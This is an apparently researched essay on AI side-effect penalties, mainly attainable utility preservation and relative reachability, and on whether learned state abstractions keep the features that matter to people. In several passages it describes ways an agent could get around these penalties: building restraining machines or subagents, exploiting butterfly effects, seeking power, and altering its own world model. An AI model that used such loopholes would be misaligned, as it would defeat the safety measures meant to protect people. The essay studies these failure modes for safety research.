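Turner's post *Attainable Utility Theory* starts from human reactions and holds that people feel an event is a big deal when it changes their beliefs about how well they can get what they want. A taxi driver who doesn't mind where the next fare goes will change plans on hearing the address, but the news has no impact in this sense because the driver is no better or worse off. One reader proposed a harder case in which an alien planet blows up, nobody could have affected it, and its joys and sufferings exactly cancel out in the reader's morality. The reader still felt an impact and Turner did not, so the theory rests partly on introspection. When another reader worried that the claim was a tautology, Turner agreed that it was, but replied that earlier work had looked for impact in vases and changed states and had hardly mentioned people's ability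 to get what they want.

A companion post, *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, applies this to representations. Scrambling stars that nobody can ever reach changes the world state enormously but makes no difference to anyone. A $20,000 bonus feels just as large to someone who has no idea what anything is made of. So the ontology, the set of things a description of the world recognises, matters less than one might expect. Turner says it "can't be ridiculous", for example by treating everything as a single state, and must let you represent what you care about.

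Anyone who adds that condition already accepts part of the argument from merged states. The position-only encoder in the vase example is adequate for a robot that only has to reach B, but clearly inadequate for the person who owns the vase. Whether an abstraction meets the condition therefore depends on whose purposes it has to serve, and much of the disagreement about AUP over learned representations is about whose purposes those should be.

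### What representation invariance covers

Turner published a more general version of AUP in a 2018 post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, some months before the *Conservative Agency* paper. The post criticises RR for needing "both a sensible world state representation and a perfect distance metric" before it can scale. An RR agent in the real world would have to turn its observations into a probability distribution over physical states, do the same for the world where it had done nothing, and decide how much each difference between the two matters.

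The 2018 version of AUP does not refer to states at all. A utility function $u$ gives a score between 0 and 1 to a history, which is a sequence of the agent's actions and observations. The attainable utility $Q_u$ is the score the agent could expect if it spent a fixed number of steps pursuing $u$ and nothing else. In outline, the penalty for an action $a$ is

$$\sum_{u} w_u\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[Q_u \mid a] - \mathbb{E}[Q_u \mid \varnothing]\,\big|,$$

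where the sum runs over all computable utility functions, $w_u$ is a weight, and the agent's model of its environment supplies the expectations.

The post lists "representation-agnostic" as a property of AUP, with a tick that can mean anything from "probably true" to "provably true". It gives no proof, but a limited version of the claim is easy to show. The formula uses only the model's predictions of what the agent will observe after each sequence of actions. Two models that make the same predictions therefore give the same penalty, even if their internal states differ.

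RR lacks this property. In the six-state vase example, breaking the vase gives an RR of 0.5. Suppose the model also records whether the number of time steps so far is odd or even, but only while the vase is whole. This adds three states and changes no prediction about the robot or the vase. Breaking the vase now cuts off six of the nine states, so RR rises to 0.67.

However, an encoder that leaves out the vase does change the predictions. If the robot's camera shows the vase, a model built on position alone can only predict a mix of whole and broken vases. The attainable value of "see a whole vase" at B is then the same whichever route the robot took. The invariance holds only between descriptions that contain the same information.

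Turner considered inaccurate models and thought they were unlikely to allow high impact in practice. An agent with a terrible model could hardly have a large impact unless someone had put it near the means of causing one. For example, to take over a power station, an agent needs a model that includes the power station. This is probably the best general reason to expect serious losses to show up in a workable representation. The argument is weaker for learned abstractions, because their errors are not spread evenly. A model shaped by reward can accurately represent everything that earns reward, and so support very effective action, while omitting what that action destroys. Turner also expected AUP to be less robust in less intelligent agents, which probably wouldn't model the connections between their abilities to achieve different goals.

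### Power as a common currency

No agent can sum over all computable utility functions, so a practical version must use only a few. *Towards a New Impact Measure* partly justifies this with a theorem that any action that changes the agent's ability to achieve its own goal also changes its ability to achieve at least one other. If the action makes an outcome more likely, and the agent's goal scores that outcome highly, then the agent can also do better on every other utility function that scores it highly, and at least one such function exists. But the theorem guarantees only one, and a small random sample of functions could easily leave it out.

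Turner conjectured that there is a "common utility achievement currency of power", where power means a position from which it is easier to achieve arbitrary goals. Money, energy and staying switched on help with nearly every goal. An action that gains or loses them therefore changes nearly all attainable values at once, so it hardly matters what the auxiliary rewards are.

Part of this view follows from arithmetic. If power is defined as the average attainable value over the auxiliary rewards, the AUP penalty is at least as large as the absolute change in power, because the average of the absolute changes in value cannot be smaller than the absolute value of the average change. Inside a learned model, the same inequality holds for the estimated change in power.

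A toy calculation roughly shows which lost options are still detectable after compression. Suppose an agent can choose one of ten final outcomes, and each auxiliary reward gives every outcome an independent random value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ available outcomes has an average value of $n/(n+1)$, which is 0.909 when all ten are available. If an encoder merges the outcomes into five pairs and each reward assigns its random values to the pairs instead, the average is 0.833 when all five pairs are available.

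| What the agent loses | Penalty over ten outcomes | Penalty over five merged pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome | 0.009 | 0 |
| One outcome from every pair | 0.076 | 0 |
| Nine of the ten outcomes | 0.409 | 0.333 |
| Everything, through shutdown | 0.909 | 0.833 |

The penalty for shutdown, or for losing nearly everything, is about the same whether it is computed over the true outcomes or the merged ones. The penalty for losing one particular outcome is very small over the true outcomes and zero after the merger. This supports Turner's view for large changes in power, but it matters which outcomes the encoder merges. If it keeps one outcome separate and merges the other nine, the agent can lose eight of those nine without any penalty, whereas the penalty over the true outcomes would have been 0.24.

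The idea that power serves most goals has also drawn criticism. Turner and colleagues later proved theorems about it, and *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) cites this work as suggesting that most reward functions favour keeping future choices open. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to recent theorems of this kind, including Turner's. These theorems concern what agents will tend to do, whereas AUP depends on a gain in power changing the auxiliary values in the penalty. That could happen even if few agents sought power, but only if the agent's model represents the resources that different goals have in common.

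### A penalty on the agent's own task reward

If the content of the auxiliary rewards hardly matters, the designer could use the agent's own task reward. The 2018 post suggests this with the phrase "gain utility, while also not changing your ability to gain utility". In 2020 Turner developed the idea for highly capable agents, because he had come to think such an agent could game a separate auxiliary reward. It could build a machine that watches its behaviour and restrains it whenever it starts to pursue the auxiliary reward. The auxiliary value would then stay flat while the agent's ability to pursue its actual task rose sharply. Using the task reward in both roles would prevent this because the two quantities would be the same.

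After several adjustments, Turner arrived at

$$R(s,a) - \beta\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V_R(s_a)] - \mathbb{E}[V_R(s_\varnothing)],\;0\big)}{V_R(s) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $R$ is the task reward and, as before, $s_a$ and $s_\varnothing$ are the states that follow the action and the no-op. The numerator is the amount by which acting, compared with waiting one step, improves the agent's prospects of future task reward. It leaves out reward collected on the spot, so the agent can earn freely as long as it does not become better placed to earn more. The denominator is what waiting costs compared with the best available action, and it stops the penalty from shrinking as the agent becomes more powerful. If waiting costs nothing, the agent simply waits.

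This variant works well with a reward-shaped model because every term is either the task reward or a value calculated from it, and a model trained for the task has to get these right anyway. Suppose the abstraction is exact in the sense defined earlier, so that merged states have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each latent state. Merged states then have the same best return over one step and, by induction, over any number of steps. The penalty computed on latent states therefore equals the penalty computed on true states, so the merging that made RR and ordinary AUP fail does not affect this variant.

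But the penalty never measured damage to vases, so it has no such measurement to lose. Suppose the vase robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching B, where the episode ends, and loses 0.1 for every step, including waiting, with no discounting. The robot's expected return is 0.9 at A and zero at B, so going through the passage lowers it and the penalty is zero. The penalty is also zero on the detour, because C is no closer to B than A is. The robot therefore breaks the vase at every $\beta$, even with full access to the true state.

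Now suppose the robot can also commandeer some other robots at A, after which one more step would net it 5. Commandeering takes a step, so the best return from A is 4.9. Waiting leaves the opportunity open, so the numerator is 5 − 4.9 = 0.1. The denominator is also 0.1, so the penalty is exactly $\beta$. The robot commandeers the others if $\beta$ is below 4 and walks straight through the vase if $\beta$ is above 4.

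The limited experimental evidence fits this picture. In a small grid with an off-switch, Turner found that the agent disabled the switch only at penalty strengths up to 0.125, whereas an agent using a simpler version of AUP with a separate auxiliary reward disabled it at strengths up to 1. In SafeLife, an agent that used the task reward as the auxiliary reward caused about the same level of side effects as an agent with no penalty.

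Victoria Krakovna, RR's lead author, rejected the variant. She expected that a penalty directly opposing the task reward would make the agent either do nothing or maximize reward, depending on $\beta$. She also gave an example of an AI that earns reward by designing new viruses in a laboratory. The variant would penalize this AI for reading biology textbooks, but not for a virus escaping and causing a pandemic if the escape didn't make the AI better at earning reward.

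Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on low-impact AI, found a loophole that applies even when the penalty measures power. An agent can build a subagent that restricts what the agent can do later, so the agent's measured ability stays low while the subagent maximizes the reward. Turner largely agreed. He has since added a note to several of these posts calling it a misconception to treat a reward function as specifying an agent's goal, which weakens any argument that infers what a trained agent will try to do directly from the reward.

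### Whether a useful model already tracks what matters to people

A reader of *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* defended state-based measures against Turner, arguing that any useful agent has an internal representation that ignores the air it displaces, because air makes no difference to its goal. If people matter so much to the agent's plans that it might need to kill them, its representation must give them a lot of weight. The reader concluded that measuring change in that representation gives a "useful impact measure for free".

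I think this is right about harm that an agent uses as a means, and wrong about harm that is a by-product.

An agent can plan to remove a guard only if its model includes the guard, and removing the guard then changes the latent state. But an agent can cause by-products without planning them, so its model can leave them out. In an example from Saisubramanian and colleagues, a self-driving car splashes pedestrians by driving through a puddle. The car has to represent the pedestrians' positions and speeds to avoid hitting them, but not whether they are dry, because that has no effect on travel time. Training on a task teaches a model to represent what affects the task, which need not match what people care about.

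Turner's theory avoids this mistake because it defines impact on people by what people can attain, but the AUP formula does not. *Towards a New Impact Measure* considers measuring what humanity can attain, calls that complicated, and uses the agent's own attainable utilities as a proxy. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also observes that the futures AUP protects are the agent's own options. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, explained the missing step in reply to the own-reward variant. The penalty limits how well the AI can pursue its reward, in the hope that people can then pursue theirs. That follows if both abilities depend on the AI's power, but Shah doubted that the penalty would work unless it was strong enough to make the agent do nothing.

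One alternative is to measure human options directly. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) bases its objective on human power, meaning people's ability to attain a wide variety of goals. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* studies side effects on a bystander who is active in the environment, and contrasts this with the usual focus on broken or unreachable objects. Both approaches require more of a representation than AUP does, because it has to include people and what they can do.

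Readers of Turner's posts also asked whose model should count. Someone who believes in ghosts may care about how happy the ghosts are. An AI could use deception to preserve the amount of ghost happiness this person expects to be able to bring about, and it is unclear what preserving the real amount would mean. Turner accepted that the formalism was not ready to serve as an explicit objective. AUP was meant to avoid the problem by discouraging the AI from disempowering people, without modeling what they want.

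### Catastrophic power and particular side effects

In a later discussion, Turner distinguished two purposes an impact measure might serve. It might stop a highly capable agent from seeking power on a catastrophic scale, or deter particular side effects, such as breaking vases or running over ten cats instead of two pigeons. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he also names limiting impact and avoiding power-seeking as separate aims.

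Turner put power first because he thought that avoiding side effects was hopeless with a superhuman agent that was free to seek power. He also expected that a clean solution for power would need no semantic structure, meaning information built into the measure about what things are and how much they matter. His view rested on what he called the catastrophic convergence conjecture, that unaligned goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they give an agent reasons to seek power. He put its probability at 70%. Krakovna was not convinced, because her escaped virus is a catastrophe without any power-seeking. She pointed out that accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change don't depend on anyone taking over the world either.

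Turner thought that AUP could make substantial progress on side effects without semantic structure, but conceded that a full solution would need it. Some effects depend on values, and an agent's options contain no information about how many pigeons a cat is worth. Others happen too far away to change what the agent can do. If its action breaks a vase on the other side of the planet, its optimal values don't reflect the damage.

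A better encoder would not fix this, since the agent's options are practically unchanged even when computed on true states. An auxiliary reward for looking at the vase would not fix it either. If the vase is 200 steps away and $\gamma$ is 0.9, discounting shrinks that reward to less than a billionth of its size. The auxiliary reward would have to depend on the vase's condition wherever the agent is, and the model would have to track that condition.

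## The view that human-relevant features must be supplied

A penalty can protect a distant vase only if someone has included the vase's condition in what it measures. Some researchers conclude from cases like this that no impact penalty can be both useful and neutral about human values. In their view, the states in RR and the auxiliary rewards in AUP already amount to a description of the world, and the penalty works only to the extent that this description matches what people care about.

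Much of the argument comes from a 2019 online discussion in which Turner asked for the *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, doubted that any measure could work in the real world unless its representation was very close to the one people use to value outcomes. Turner asked how this fitted with the fact that AUP does not depend on how a model labels its states. Filan answered that the distribution of reward functions "effectively defines a representation", and that if this representation differs too much from the human one, the penalty either forbids any realistic action or fails to deter the harms people care about.

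Krakovna argued that we should expect a mismatch because most details of the physical world are things like the positions of air molecules, so random auxiliary rewards would mostly favour particular arrangements of air. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) repeats Armstrong's argument that looking only at large objects does not help. An AI's actions might push the Earth slightly off balance and shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years, and killing everyone would be trivial by comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced.

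In a 2021 interview on Filan's podcast AXRP, Krakovna recounted another of Armstrong's examples, in which a robot on its planned path would knock a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but somebody may mind if it is special, so a penalty needs some information about people to treat the two spills differently. Krakovna had doubts about the example but agreed with Shah that a useful measure probably cannot be neutral about values. That view is compatible with Turner's attainable utility theory, which defines impact by what people can attain, but not with the hope that arbitrary auxiliary rewards will be enough.

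### Butterfly effects

A description that merges too little makes the penalty useless, just as the position-only encoder did by merging too much. Filan's example in the 2019 discussion is a running computer, which gives off heat that moves particles in the atmosphere and changes later weather. People then do things at different times, meet different people and have different children. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, call this the fundamental challenge for the whole approach, because everything an AI does or doesn't do alters the physical future.

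A small example shows the effect on a penalty. Suppose the air permanently settles into one of two patterns, depending on whether a robot moves or waits. A vase starts out whole, and the robot can break it under either pattern but can never mend it. This gives four true states. If the robot waits, it can still reach two of them. If it moves, it can reach neither of those two, whether or not it breaks the vase, so undiscounted RR is 2/4 in both cases. For AUP, let each auxiliary reward assign every state an independent random value between 0 and 1, and let the robot attain the highest value among the states it can still reach. The table gives the average penalty for moving, compared with waiting.

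| What the encoder keeps | RR, vase left whole | RR, vase broken | AUP, vase left whole | AUP, vase broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air and vase | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Vase only | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Air only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With full information about the air and the vase, RR cannot distinguish a careful robot from a careless one. AUP distinguishes them slightly better, but the robot that leaves the vase whole still receives four fifths of the penalty for breaking it. Both penalties work only when the encoder discards information about the air and keeps information about the vase. Krakovna made a similar point about chaotic worlds, where an agent cannot keep particular states reachable but can preserve options. Breaking a vase makes a reward for having vases harder to satisfy whatever the air is doing, but somebody still has to choose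 that reward.

People avoid the problem by counting only the effects they can easily predict. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. Partly because the AI serves apricots instead of biscuits, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins by that one vote. Armstrong and Levinstein would still call the breakfast low impact, because many minor events could have swung such a close election. They therefore compare what the AI can predict in advance will happen with what it predicts would happen if it had never been switched on. In a footnote, they add that this is easier with a limited AI, because an AI that finds an outcome hard to predict will give it similar probabilities in both cases.

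This suggests deliberately giving the agent a weak world model. Krakovna raised this option in 2019 and noted that it would make the agent less useful. Lindner and colleagues reject it because an agent has to predict the consequences of its actions to avoid side effects. They add that coarse features do not remove the sensitivity either, since small disturbances can change something as coarse as the weather.

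The more serious risk is that a capable agent uses butterfly effects on purpose. Krakovna warned that a penalty that ignores these effects may give the agent an incentive to cause them. A cook that could predict how each breakfast changes a vote could decide the election by choosing the menu. If the agent uses the same weak model to plan and to compute the penalty, it cannot foresee the vote and so cannot aim at it, although trial and error might still reinforce a breakfast that happens to increase reward. If a strong model chooses the actions and a weak one computes the penalty, the agent can plan any effect that only the strong model predicts without being penalized for it.

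On AXRP, Krakovna said that penalizing butterfly effects and not penalizing them are both problematic. She wondered, but did not know, whether an incentive to act in ways people can understand would help, since a cook that serves apricots to someone who wants biscuits would have trouble explaining why.

### How coarse the description should be

In the same interview, Krakovna says the state representation should be as coarse as possible while still capturing differences in the human reward function. If people care whether a vase is red or green, the representation has to distinguish the two colors, but it can ignore the positions of the vase's molecules. This is a reward-shaped abstraction that uses people's reward instead of the task reward.

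The encoder also has to separate states that have the same value now but lead to different values later. A vase that is about to fall may currently be worth as much to its owner as one that stands firmly, so an encoder based only on present value could merge them. Copying human perception is not enough either. Krakovna observed in 2019 that an agent unable to see air molecules would usefully ignore them, but that an agent limited to human senses might also miss poisonous gas in a room.

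Krakovna hoped that an agent would learn such a representation by doing tasks that people assign. A household robot that handles objects all day will probably develop internal features for them, and designers could define the penalty over those features. She had not tried this, and it would help with vases only if some of the robot's tasks involved vases.

### Features that designers and users name

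Armstrong and Levinstein wanted designers to choose the features directly. Their AI loses task utility in proportion to a measure of impact, $R$. The designers pick millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds with the same values for all of them count as the same world. With $V_w$ for the list of values in world $w$, and $X$ for the event that the AI is switched on, one version of the measure is

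$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|.$$

The quantities need not matter to anyone, because the designers choose such a wide range of them that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some. The definitions can also be rough. The Shanghai figure, for example, could be defined as whatever signal comes down a particular wire. But the designers have to leave out anything tied too closely to the AI's own operation, such as its electricity use.

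Taken literally, this version of $R$ can be tiny even if the AI changes the world completely. Suppose the likely outcomes are spread evenly over $N$ combinations of values if the AI is on, and over $N$ entirely different ones if it is off. The probability of any one combination then differs by at most $1/N$, which is negligible when the possible combinations outnumber the particles in the reachable universe, as Armstrong and Levinstein intend. $R$ is large only if the AI makes one combination much more or less likely. Armstrong and Levinstein offered this version as one option among several and suggested that softer versions might also work.

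The scheme assumes that the AI's model already represents all the chosen quantities and can predict each of them with and without the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein saw that if designers define $R$ carelessly, a change in how the AI preprocesses its inputs could change what $R$ means. This weakness applies directly to learned encoders. The list of chosen quantities is also meant to catch sweeping changes, so it would probably not register a broken vase.

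Whitelisting works at the level of household objects. Turner, writing as TurnTrout, proposed it in *Worrying about the Vase* in June 2018, a few months before AUP. The agent divides what it sees into objects and assigns probabilities to what each one is. Videos of acceptable behaviour show which changes it may cause, and it is penalised for all others in proportion to how much probability moves. If an action lowers its belief that something is a whole vase from 95% to 5%, and no video showed a vase breaking, the penalty is proportional to that 90-point shift. In another version, objects are points in a learned latent space, and the penalty depends on the distance between the change the agent caused and the nearest permitted one.

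Turner tested the method in 100 randomly generated grids with simulated sensor noise. At reasonable noise levels, the whitelisting agent finished every level without a side effect, while an ordinary Q-learning agent broke more than 80 vases. The simulation supplied the object classes, so the result shows that the penalty works once an agent can recognise a vase, but the experiment did not test whether a learned encoder would recognise one.

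Whitelisting assumes that the world divides into discrete objects, that the agent's categories cover the vast majority of bad side effects, directly or indirectly, and that these categories don't change. The latent version requires the latent space to capture most of the relevant side effects, which Turner considered a slightly weaker assumption. An incomplete whitelist only makes the agent too cautious, but the agent receives no penalty for harms that its categories miss. In Turner's example, an agent that erases a hard drive by passing a strong magnet over it is not penalized, because the drive is still a hard drive afterwards. The categories can also shift as the agent learns. An agent forbidden to break up a tiled floor might come to see the floor as separate tiles and no longer regard removing them as a side effect. Naiff and Goel raise the same worry about impact measures in general,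 and add that an agent may have an incentive to alter its own world model so that its actions appear to have little impact.

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh describe an agent that by default changes only features the user has explicitly permitted. It can ask about other features, and it chooses its question by minimax regret, which minimizes the worst possible shortfall from the best plan. In their example, a person tells a robot to turn off a switch in a room that contains a carpet, and the quickest route may have side effects the person did not think to mention. Their follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers cases where no plan is known to be safe. The agent then asks about as few features as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

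This method needs little advance knowledge of human values, because the robot asks the user for it. But it works in a factored decision process, whose state is already a list of separate features, and the user has to understand each feature well enough to answer. The robot cannot ask about anything missing from that list, such as a carpet.

### Preferences read from the state of the world

A person's surroundings already contain some of this information. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. If someone has lived for a while in a room with a fragile vase and the vase is still whole, they probably took care not to break it.

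Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, infers Alice's reward from the observed state. It assumes that her reward is a weighted sum of features, $\theta^\top f(s)$, where $f(s)$ lists the features of state $s$ and $\theta$ holds their weights. It also assumes that she acted for a known number of steps and tended to choose actions that served this reward. The algorithm then finds the weights that make the observed state most likely, averaging over the paths she might have taken to it. The robot maximizes this inferred reward together with its task reward.

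Shah and colleagues compared the inference method with RR in small grids. Both avoided a vase and a breakable toy train. In another grid, the train needed a new battery, and the task reward did not mention the train. The inference robot kept the train running because it inferred from the missing battery and the running train that Alice wanted it to run. RR penalized using up the battery, so it let the train stop. When the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, her behaviour gave no evidence about it, and the inference robot broke it while RR avoided it. The inference robot also avoided this vase if it did not know where Alice had started, because some of her possible routes then passed the vase.

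In the 2019 discussion, Krakovna cited the method as learning what is in effect an impact measure with "zero human input". The method does learn the weights without human input, but Shah and colleagues wrote the features by hand, including the number of broken vases. They also gave the robot the true dynamics of the environment, since without them it is hard to tell which features of the room result from Alice's actions. They noted that the method would not infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, even though they need it, because no human action put it there.

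Krakovna and colleagues instead propose a future task approach, in which side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place, such as putting flowers in the vase. They write that this reduces defining side effects to "the simpler problem of defining possible future tasks". The agent receives an auxiliary reward for remaining able to complete randomly drawn tasks, each of which is to reach some goal state. A baseline policy, which they assume is given, filters out tasks that would have become impossible anyway.

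In a deterministic environment, the future task reward gives the agent the same incentive as RR. Suppose a goal is $n$ steps from the agent's actual state and $n'$ steps from the baseline state. The future task reward is $\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$, which equals $\min(\gamma^n, \gamma^{n'})$. The RR penalty is $\max(\gamma^{n'} - \gamma^n, 0)$, which equals $\gamma^{n'} - \min(\gamma^n, \gamma^{n'})$. The agent cannot affect $\gamma^{n'}$, so increasing the reward reduces the penalty by the same amount.

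The derivation explains why lost options matter, but not which options count. It draws goal states with equal probability from a list that must already separate whole vases from broken ones. In the example with the air and the vase, equal probability over the four true states would also make every task require a particular pattern of air. On AXRP, Krakovna suggested giving more weight to tasks that are likely or important to people, though she thought this might be unnecessary if the states already captured what people care about.

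### Whether value learning then does all the work

If people have to supply the features, the penalty may add little. Filan suspected that choosing the right representation would take about as much human input as value learning, which means teaching an AI what people want. He argued that designers could then use the learned values and drop the penalty, but called this "more of an impression than a belief". Another participant said that studying RR had shown how value-laden a description of states must be for a statistical measure over them to be meaningful, and doubted that solving impact separately brought alignment any closer. Shah similarly argues that a measure can hardly be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and leave the AI useful all at once.

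Krakovna replied that an impact measure is worth having if it is easier to design than a full account of human values, even if it depends on those values. She thought that a broad enough sample of what people care about, with generalization covering the rest, might meet this standard. On AXRP, she added that keeping the impact penalty separate from the task reward may also help interpretability by making the penalty easier to inspect.

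Naiff and Goel give the fullest reply. An impact measure mainly has to be accurate for actions near the low-impact region where the agent should stay, whereas a full objective has to rank every outcome well. Overestimating an impact reduces performance somewhat but is otherwise safe. Loose proxies can also work. People would call the moon's disappearance high-impact because of its many consequences, even if they did not care about the moon itself. People who disagree about whether an event is good may still agree that it is large. In Naiff and Goel's example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful. If people also disagree about size, designers can use the highest estimate.

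The earlier example of the robot that has to get from A to B shows roughly how much error a penalty can tolerate. If $\beta = 1$, AUP is computed on true states, and the "vase intact" auxiliary reward is multiplied by a weight $w$, the penalty for the direct route becomes $0.45 + 4.5w$, while the detour's stays at 0.45. The direct route saves only 0.1 in step costs, so the robot goes around the vase whenever $w$ is above about 0.022. The designer could undervalue the vase by a factor of 40, or overvalue it by any amount, without changing the robot's choice. In a full objective, greatly overvaluing vases might lead the robot to guard them or make more.

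This tolerance covers wrong weights but not missing features. An encoder that merges whole and broken vases has the same effect here as setting $w$ to zero, and the robot then goes through the vase. The error also underestimates impact in the region where Naiff and Goel require accuracy, because breaking the vase registers as no impact. A proxy can make up for the omission only if the harm also disturbs something the encoder records. That is plausible for the loss of the moon or a takeover of the world's resources, but much less so for a vase. Overestimates are also tolerable only up to a point, since an agent penalized for every movement of the air cannot act.

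## What a model trained for reward is free to discard

Turner expected serious losses to show up in any model good enough to act on, and Krakovna hoped that ordinary household tasks would teach an agent the features people care about. Work on state abstraction is relevant to both views because it establishes which facts a model can drop and still be perfect for its task, and these can include the condition of a vase. It also shows what a designer would have to add before AUP or RR could rely on the model.

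### Five criteria for merging states

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) ranks five criteria for deciding when an abstraction may merge two states. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) restates them along with the main theorems. The table lists the criteria from strictest to loosest. Its last column gives the penalties that each criterion supports, meaning those for which the latent model is certain to give correct values.

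| Criterion | What merged states must share | Penalties it supports |
|---|---|---|
| $\phi_{\text{model}}$ | rewards, and probabilities of moving to each latent state | AUP with any auxiliary reward that depends only on the latent state; RR between fibers |
| $\phi_{Q^\pi}$ | the action values of every policy | AUP with the task reward as the only auxiliary reward |
| $\phi_{Q^*}$ | the optimal action values | the same |
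| $\phi_{a^*}$ | the best action and its value | none |
| $\phi_{\pi^*}$ | the best action | none |

A policy that is optimal in the latent model is also optimal in the real environment under the first four criteria, but may not be under $\phi_{\pi^*}$. The important loss for penalties occurs earlier, at $\phi_{a^*}$, which retains the value of the best action but not the value of the no-op. AUP compares every action with the no-op.

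The two criteria based on action values retain the no-op's value, but only for the task reward. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5 and a robot can take a job in either of two states. In one, the job gives a reward of 1 immediately and leaves the robot in an empty room. In the other, it gives no immediate reward but leaves the robot in a room where it collects 2, which discounting reduces to 1. The job is worth 1 in both states whatever the robot does later, so $\phi_{Q^\pi}$ can merge them. The merged state then doesn't determine which room the robot can reach, so RR fails. Turner's 2020 own-reward variant fails too, because it ignores immediate reward and counts only the value of what follows the job, which is 2 in one case and 0 in the other.

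$\phi_{\text{model}}$ avoids this problem. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) equates it with bisimulation, although *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* finds that bisimulation permits somewhat coarser merging. If an auxiliary reward depends only on the latent state, a designer can substitute it for the task reward and the merged states will still meet the criterion, so the latent model also gives the correct optimal values for that reward.

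But even $\phi_{\text{model}}$ preserves only the dynamics between latent states, not movement inside a fiber. The position-only encoder in the vase example meets this criterion, so it meets the other four too. In a similar case from Walsh and colleagues' test world, an agent moves around a grid and can also raise two numbers, Color and Counter. The reward for raising Color gets lower as Color rises, while the reward for raising Counter is always −1. The abstractions based on $\phi_{Q^*}$ and $\phi_{a^*}$ both dropped Counter, even though the agent can change it at any time. The $\phi_{Q^*}$ abstraction kept the agent's position and Color, but the $\phi_{a^*}$ abstraction dropped Color because raising it is never the best action. The definition of $\phi_{\text{model}}$ would also allow an encoder to drop Counter.

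These exact criteria merge little when no two situations are exactly alike, so *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) studies approximate versions. The paper's guarantee concerns behavior on the task, so relaxing the criteria gives an impact penalty no additional protection.

### Value equivalence

A second theory concerns the model that predicts what happens next. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the Bellman update, a standard step in calculating values. It takes a function $v$ that scores each state and replaces each score with the expected reward for the next action plus the discounted score of the state that follows:

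$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\big],$$

where policy $\pi$ chooses $a$. Repeating the update from any starting scores converges to the value of $\pi$. A model is value equivalent to the environment for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$ if its own updates, written $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$, satisfy

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

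Adding a policy to $\Pi$ or a function to $\mathcal{V}$ adds a requirement, so the class of acceptable models shrinks or stays the same. If $\Pi$ and $\mathcal{V}$ contain all policies and all functions, only the true model remains. A designer doesn't have to list every function, because equivalence for the functions in $\mathcal{V}$ extends to all their weighted sums (their span). Once the rewards are known, this follows from the linearity of expectations. For example, a model that predicts the correct average of $v_1$ and of $v_2$ at the next step also predicts the correct average of $3v_1 - 2v_2$.

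Grimm and colleagues also bound how much freedom the requirements leave. With known rewards, $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions, the set of acceptable transition models has dimension at most

$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big).$$

The vase robot has six states and three actions, since it can wait or move to either of the other two positions. Three policies are enough to cover every action in every state, so $m = 3$. The bound is $6(18 - 3k)$, which is 72 for $k = 2$ functions and 0 for $k = 6$, when only the true model is left.

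The bound gives only an upper limit on the freedom, but the robot's world is simple enough to count the actual amount. Each function in the table below equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

| Functions the model must predict | $k$ | Bound on dimension | Dimension actually left |
|---|---|---|---|
| "at A", "at B" | 2 | 72 | 18 |
| "at A", "at B", "vase whole" | 3 | 54 | 0 |
| any six independent functions | 6 | 0 | 0 |

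The first pair of functions determines where every move ends, but not the probability that the vase is whole afterwards. That probability is a free number for each of the 18 combinations of state and action. Adding the function "vase whole" determines all 18 numbers. So a model doesn't need to predict everything to keep information about the vase, but at least one of the functions used in its training has to depend on the vase, and a reward for reaching B does not.

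Training for reward also constrains a model less than this count implies. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) defines a looser standard that requires only the correct final value of each policy. Many models can meet it even when $\Pi$ contains every policy, and planning in any of those models still gives optimal behavior. If part of the state does not affect the value of any policy in $\Pi$, the model is "free to assign arbitrary dynamics" to that part. The paper's example is the background of an image. In the robot's case, a model in which broken vases mend themselves gives the correct value to every policy that chooses actions by position.

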